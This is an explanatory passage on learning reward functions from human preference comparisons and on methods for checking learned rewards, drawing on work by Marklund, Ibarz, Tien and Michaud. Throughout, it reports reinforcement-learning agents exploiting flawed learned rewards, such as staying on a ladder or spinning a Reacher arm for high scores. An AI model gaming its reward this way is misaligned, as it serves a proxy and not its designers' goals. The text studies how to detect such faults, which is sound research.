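In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder to reach a key. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, explain this as a confusion between reward and value. A state's reward is what the agent gains by being there, while its value also includes the rewards likely to follow. The top of the ladder has no reward of its own, but it has a high value because the key is close.

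People asked to compare short clips probably judge by value. A chess player shown two fragments of a game may well choose the one in which the opponent loses a queen, though the player only wants to win. The standard Bradley-Terry fit adds up the rewards within each clip and leaves out what comes later, so it can fit the player's choice only by assigning a reward to capturing queens.

Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show how much harm this can do. It can be described as a delivery job. A robot waits an average of 15 steps for a parcel. It then spends one step on the stairs, for a reward of −1, and one step delivering the parcel, for a reward of 20, before going back to wait. A round takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.12 per step. The worst the robot can do is stay on the stairs indefinitely, which earns −1 per step.

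From the stairs, the robot earns 19 in the next two steps and returns to the waiting room. Two average steps earn 2.24, so being on the stairs is worth 19 − 2.24 = 16.8 more than waiting. The same calculation gives 20 − 1.12 = 18.9 for the delivery step.

| State | True reward | Value compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| On the stairs | −1 | 16.8 |
| Delivering | 20 | 18.9 |

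Suppose people compare single moves from the same starting point and judge them by value. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough such comparisons, the standard fit learns the last column as the reward. Standing on the stairs then earns 16.8 per step, while a full round averages (16.8 + 18.9)/17 = 2.1, so the best policy under the fitted reward is to stay on the stairs forever.

A much smaller error has the same effect. If the fitted reward is correct except that it gives $x$ for a step on the stairs, stopping there is better when

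$$x > \frac{x + 20}{17}, \quad \text{that is, when } x > 1.25$$

A stairs reward just over a sixteenth of the delivery reward is therefore enough. If the average wait is 150 steps instead of 15, the threshold drops to 0.13. The confusion is most harmful when the agent can rarely return to the goal but can easily stay at a step on the way to it. The key is an example, because the agent can collect it only once but can stand on the ladder indefinitely.

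The ladder example is weaker evidence about human judgment than it seems. Ibarz and colleagues took each frozen reward from the best of several runs, and they had only one run per game with human labels, so the labels almost certainly came from a program that compared game scores. Such a program would not prefer a clip because the agent was about to get the key. A likelier cause is that each clip lasted 25 steps, so a clip in which the agent gets the key usually also shows it approaching. The network could give part of the reward to the approach and still predict the labels.

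The human labels provide better evidence. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, although hitting is only a means to scoring. The rewards learned from their labels sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball for an easy hit when play restarted.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose fitting two functions together, one for reward and one for the value the person assigns to the last state of each clip. The chess player's choice can then count as evidence that losing a queen makes defeat more likely, without attaching a reward to the loss itself. In their simulations, the method recovered the true reward even when the person was wrong about how the environment worked. Comparing finished runs is a simpler precaution, since the person then has no later events to take into account.

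### Refitting and retraining

A crash counts as much as 10 metres in one reward and 300 in the other. The easiest check is to fit the reward again to the same answers from different random starting weights. If a crash still counts as much as about 300 metres, the starting weights didn't produce that figure. The Lunar Lander fits by Muslimani and colleagues would fail this check for the exact size of the landing bonus, but in all of them the bonus was larger, relative to distance, than in the default reward.

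Refitting to new answers tests whether the ratio depended on a few unusual pairs or careless choices. Refitting can't expose a fault that all the clips share, such as crashes that happen only at high speed. In an itch-scratching task, Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326, and the success rate stayed below 2%. The new clips should therefore come from different agents and situations.

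Training a new agent on the frozen reward tests whether the reward works without the original agent. If the new agent drives badly, we can compare its return under the learned reward with that of a known good drive. As with a hand-written reward, this comparison shows whether the reward is wrong or the agent failed to maximise it.

Tien and colleagues trained HalfCheetah agents on rewards learned from different numbers of comparisons. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward assigned a return of 1,608 to the agent trained on it and 1,101 to a much better runner, so the reward was at fault. With 52,326 comparisons, the agent still ran poorly, but the reward ranked the better runner higher, with a return of 816 against the agent's 191.

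### Changing one feature at a time

A learned reward can also be tested with made-up inputs that differ in only one way. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, did this in a small grid world where the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square. When the agent arrives, it hides the goal from the picture. A network trained to predict the reward was accurate on ordinary runs.

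The researchers began with a saliency map, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. The network responded almost entirely to the picture after the move, though the true rule also depends on where the goal was in the picture before it. They guessed that the network had learned to give 1 point whenever no goal was visible. When they removed the goal from the picture, the output was close to 1 even though the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal, the output was close to 0 even though the agent had just reached the first.

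In the Atari game Seaquest, the same kind of test showed that a learned reward depended mostly on the score display. In Breakout, the learned reward depended on the ball because the score display updates one step too late to help.

This check shows whether the reward responds to a stand-in for what people care about, but not whether the stand-in will cause bad behaviour. In a grid with two goals, the faulty reward gave the wrong numbers, but agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The faulty reward would have failed badly if the grid had contained an object that removed the goals, because the agent would have earned reward for using that object.

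With a linear reward, we learn nothing new by changing an input, since each unit of change shifts the output by exactly the input's weight. The designer has to change the clips instead. To test whether the 300 metres really reflect crashing, the designer can collect pairs of drives at the same speed, one with a crash and one without, and pairs at different speeds with no crash. If the ratio falls a long way when the reward is refitted with these pairs included, the earlier fit had attributed the effect of something else to crashes.

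### Asking about the disputed pair

The most direct check is to show people two drives that the two rewards rank differently. Suppose one drive covers 100 metres more than the other but ends in a crash. The hand-written reward subtracts the equivalent of 10 metres for a crash, so it ranks that drive 90 metres ahead. The fitted reward subtracts 300, so it ranks the same drive 200 metres behind. If people choose the safe drive, the hand-written penalty is too low, and if they choose the one that crashes, the fitted penalty is too high.

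Either answer rules out one of the two ratios but doesn't prove the other, because it sets only a lower or an upper limit. Two more questions, with leads of 250 and 350 metres, would show whether 300 is about right. Both drives should run to their end, so that people judge what happened rather than what they expect to happen next.

Ibarz and colleagues found that their human annotators mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. At a 10% error rate, the majority of three independent answers is wrong about 3% of the time, which is a reason to ask several people before discarding either reward.

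People can check a reward that has no readable weights by comparing a run from an agent trained on it with a known good run. Anyone who compared the spinning Reacher arm with one that reaches the target would see that the second is better, but the learned reward gave the spinning arm 45.0 and the other 3.4.

Adding the answer to the data may not fix the reward. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploits only when labelling had stopped, and concluded that continued feedback during training prevents them. Tien and colleagues added comparisons with the agent's ten latest runs in each of 50 rounds, but the agents still failed even though accuracy stayed high. The from-scratch method in the tomato garden was similarly unreliable from one round to the next, so each refitted reward needs a new agent and a new comparison.
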